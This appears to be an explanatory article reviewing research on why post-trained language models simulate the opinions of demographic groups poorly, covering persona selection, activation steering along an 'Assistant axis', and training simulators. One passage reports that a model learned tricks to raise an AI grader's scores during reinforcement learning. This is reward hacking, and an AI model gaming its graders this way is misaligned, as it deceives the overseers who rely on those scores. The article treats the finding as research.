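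The effect of post-training also depends on model size. Among models with more than 10 billion parameters, post-trained models did better than their base versions, with some exceptions, but among smaller models they often did worse. Qwen2.5 72B scored 13 before post-training and 28 after, while the post-trained OLMo 2 7B scored −21, far worse than guessing equal shares. The comparison isn't entirely fair because the researchers used the method best suited to each kind of model, reading token probabilities from base models and asking post-trained models for percentages.

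### One character imitating everyone

Researchers have proposed two explanations for how post-training affects a model's simulations of people. *The Persona Selection Model*, by Marks, Lindsey and Olah of Anthropic (2026), gives the first explanation. It proposes that a model learns to simulate many characters during pretraining, and that post-training refines one of them, the Assistant, who then answers users.

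Grief-Albert and colleagues apply this idea to surveys. A base model continuing an interview with a Democrat writes as the Democrat, but a chat model told to answer as a Democrat may write as the Assistant doing an impression of one. A hundred impressions by the same character would vary less than a hundred real Democrats, and they might exaggerate whatever the Assistant considers typical. That would fit the finding that chat models' portrayals were even more exaggerated than outsiders' imitations.

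In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) found evidence of such a character inside three open chat models. They told each model to play 275 roles, such as a consultant, a jester or a ghost, and recorded its average activations for each role. The roles differed mainly in how much they resembled the model's normal behaviour as an assistant. They then calculated the direction from the average activations across roles to those of the default Assistant.

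Pushing the activations along this direction changed how fully a model took on a role. When Qwen 3 32B played an economist and was asked where it came from, it normally replied that it was a language model developed by Alibaba, so a model can adopt a role while keeping its identity as an AI. When pushed away from the Assistant, it claimed to have been born in São Paulo. Stronger pushes often produced mystical, theatrical prose. The roles were mostly occupations and fictional types, and Lu and colleagues did not test whether a push makes a simulated Democrat's opinions more realistic.

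### A simple loss of variety

The other explanation needs no characters. Post-training rewards replies that people or automatic graders prefer, which could make likely answers more likely and unlikely ones rarer. One simple way to describe this is to raise each answer's probability to a power k and rescale the results to total 1:

new share of an answer = pᵏ ÷ (sum of pᵏ over all answers)

Suppose 60% of one group and 40% of another support a policy, a gap of 20 points. A base model that shrinks the gap to 70% of its size predicts 57% and 43%. If post-training has the same effect as k = 3, these predictions become about 70% and 30%, a gap of 40 points. A loss of variety could therefore turn a base model's understated gap into the twofold exaggeration that Grief-Albert and colleagues measured, even if the model never imitates anyone.

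The same process shrinks the gap on one-sided questions. For example, predictions of 90% and 80% become 99.9% and 98.5%. The gap on these questions also shrinks when every simulated member gives the group's most common answer.

If this is all that post-training does, reversing the calculation should undo the damage. Meister and colleagues tried something close to this by flattening the models' probabilities for the answer letters. GPT-4's error fell from 0.550 to 0.273, lower than the error from giving every answer an equal share, so overconfidence caused much of its error. But Llama 3 70B's error fell only from 0.495 to 0.469, so a loss of variety does not seem to explain that model's errors.

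The higher temperature in the study by Grief-Albert and colleagues is a weaker test. It makes every word more random, so a model's answers may differ in wording but not in opinion.

### An experiment that could separate the explanations

Grief-Albert and colleagues suggest finding out which stage of post-training removes the variety, and whether simulations of different groups use the same internal representations. With tools from the other studies, a researcher could run a more direct test by giving a base model and its post-trained version the same backstories, then changing the post-trained model and checking whether its answers for each group return to the base model's.

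| Change to the post-trained model | If the Assistant is imitating everyone | If the model has only lost variety |
|---|---|---|
| Flatten its answer shares | Groups still differ in the wrong ways | Answers return to the base model's |
| Replace the chat with a plain interview transcript | Answers move towards the base model's | Answers stay too uniform |
| Push its activations away from the Assistant | Answers move towards the base model's | No more effect than a random push of the same size |

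The transcript test would work because post-trained models still behave much like base models outside a chat. Marks and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a poem about cats without using the usual chat format. The model treated the request as part of a computer file and continued the file instead of writing a poem.

But the Assistant's preferences can affect other text too. In another test, a user wrote that a coin flip would decide between a harmless probability problem and a request for help poisoning a city's water. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to continue the user's message instead of replying to it. It wrote that the coin had landed on the side for the harmless task 88% of the time and on the other side 1%. Across many versions of this test, its base model typically gave both sides about equal probability. An interview transcript might therefore not remove the Assistant's influence completely.

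The transcript test has a second weakness. Post-training might reduce variety mainly in chats, in which case a return to the base model's answers would fit both explanations. The push is more informative, provided it is gentle enough to avoid the theatrical prose. Both explanations could also be partly right, since relying on a single character is one way for a model to lose variety.

### Training a model to simulate people

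In *OdysSim*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid the problem by training a model to behave like many people instead of one assistant. They started from the base version of Qwen3 8B because they expected assistant training to have made the chat version too agreeable and uniform. They trained it further on 21.4 million interactions from 62 public datasets, including online conversations, role-play and psychology experiments. Where a conversation had no information about the speaker, a language model described the speaker based on the first 60% of the conversation.

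This training raised the model's average score on 23 simulation tasks from 26.9 to 41.1. The researchers then used reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers, to train a specialist model for each task, and merged the specialists into one model. The merged model was best or tied for best on 8 of the 23 tasks, more than any of the leading models in the comparison. Its replies were also closer to people's in length, formatting and word choice.

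Descriptions of the speakers seem to have helped. When Zhou and colleagues trained a smaller model without them, its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose by 13%. This fits the idea that a model predicts people better when it has information about the speaker.

*OdysSim* is weaker evidence about opinions, because most of its tasks test conversation, social skills or reasoning about other people. The rise from 26.9 to 41.1 also measures the benefit of the extra training, not of starting from a base model. When a language model graded the answers during reinforcement learning, the trained model learned tricks that raised its scores, and the researchers had to build detectors for them.

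### What the models knew before post-training

The comparisons suggest that much of a model's information about groups comes from pretraining. All three base models in the study by Grief-Albert and colleagues placed the groups in roughly the right order without having been trained as assistants. Two of them also estimated answer shares better than a guess of equal shares. Probing results also support this conclusion, since probes can extract more about groups from a model's activations than its answers convey.

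Post-training makes a model better at turning what it has learned into a percentage, but less able to produce a realistic range of individual answers. It may also teach the model new facts. The larger assistants' better estimates could come from those facts or from understanding the question better, and these studies can't distinguish the two explanations.

It is also unclear whether the results apply to the strongest models. The leading American laboratories do not release the base versions of their frontier models, so only the laboratories themselves can repeat the comparison on them. Anthropic has compared Claude Sonnet 4.5 with its base version on coin flips, but not on the opinions of groups.
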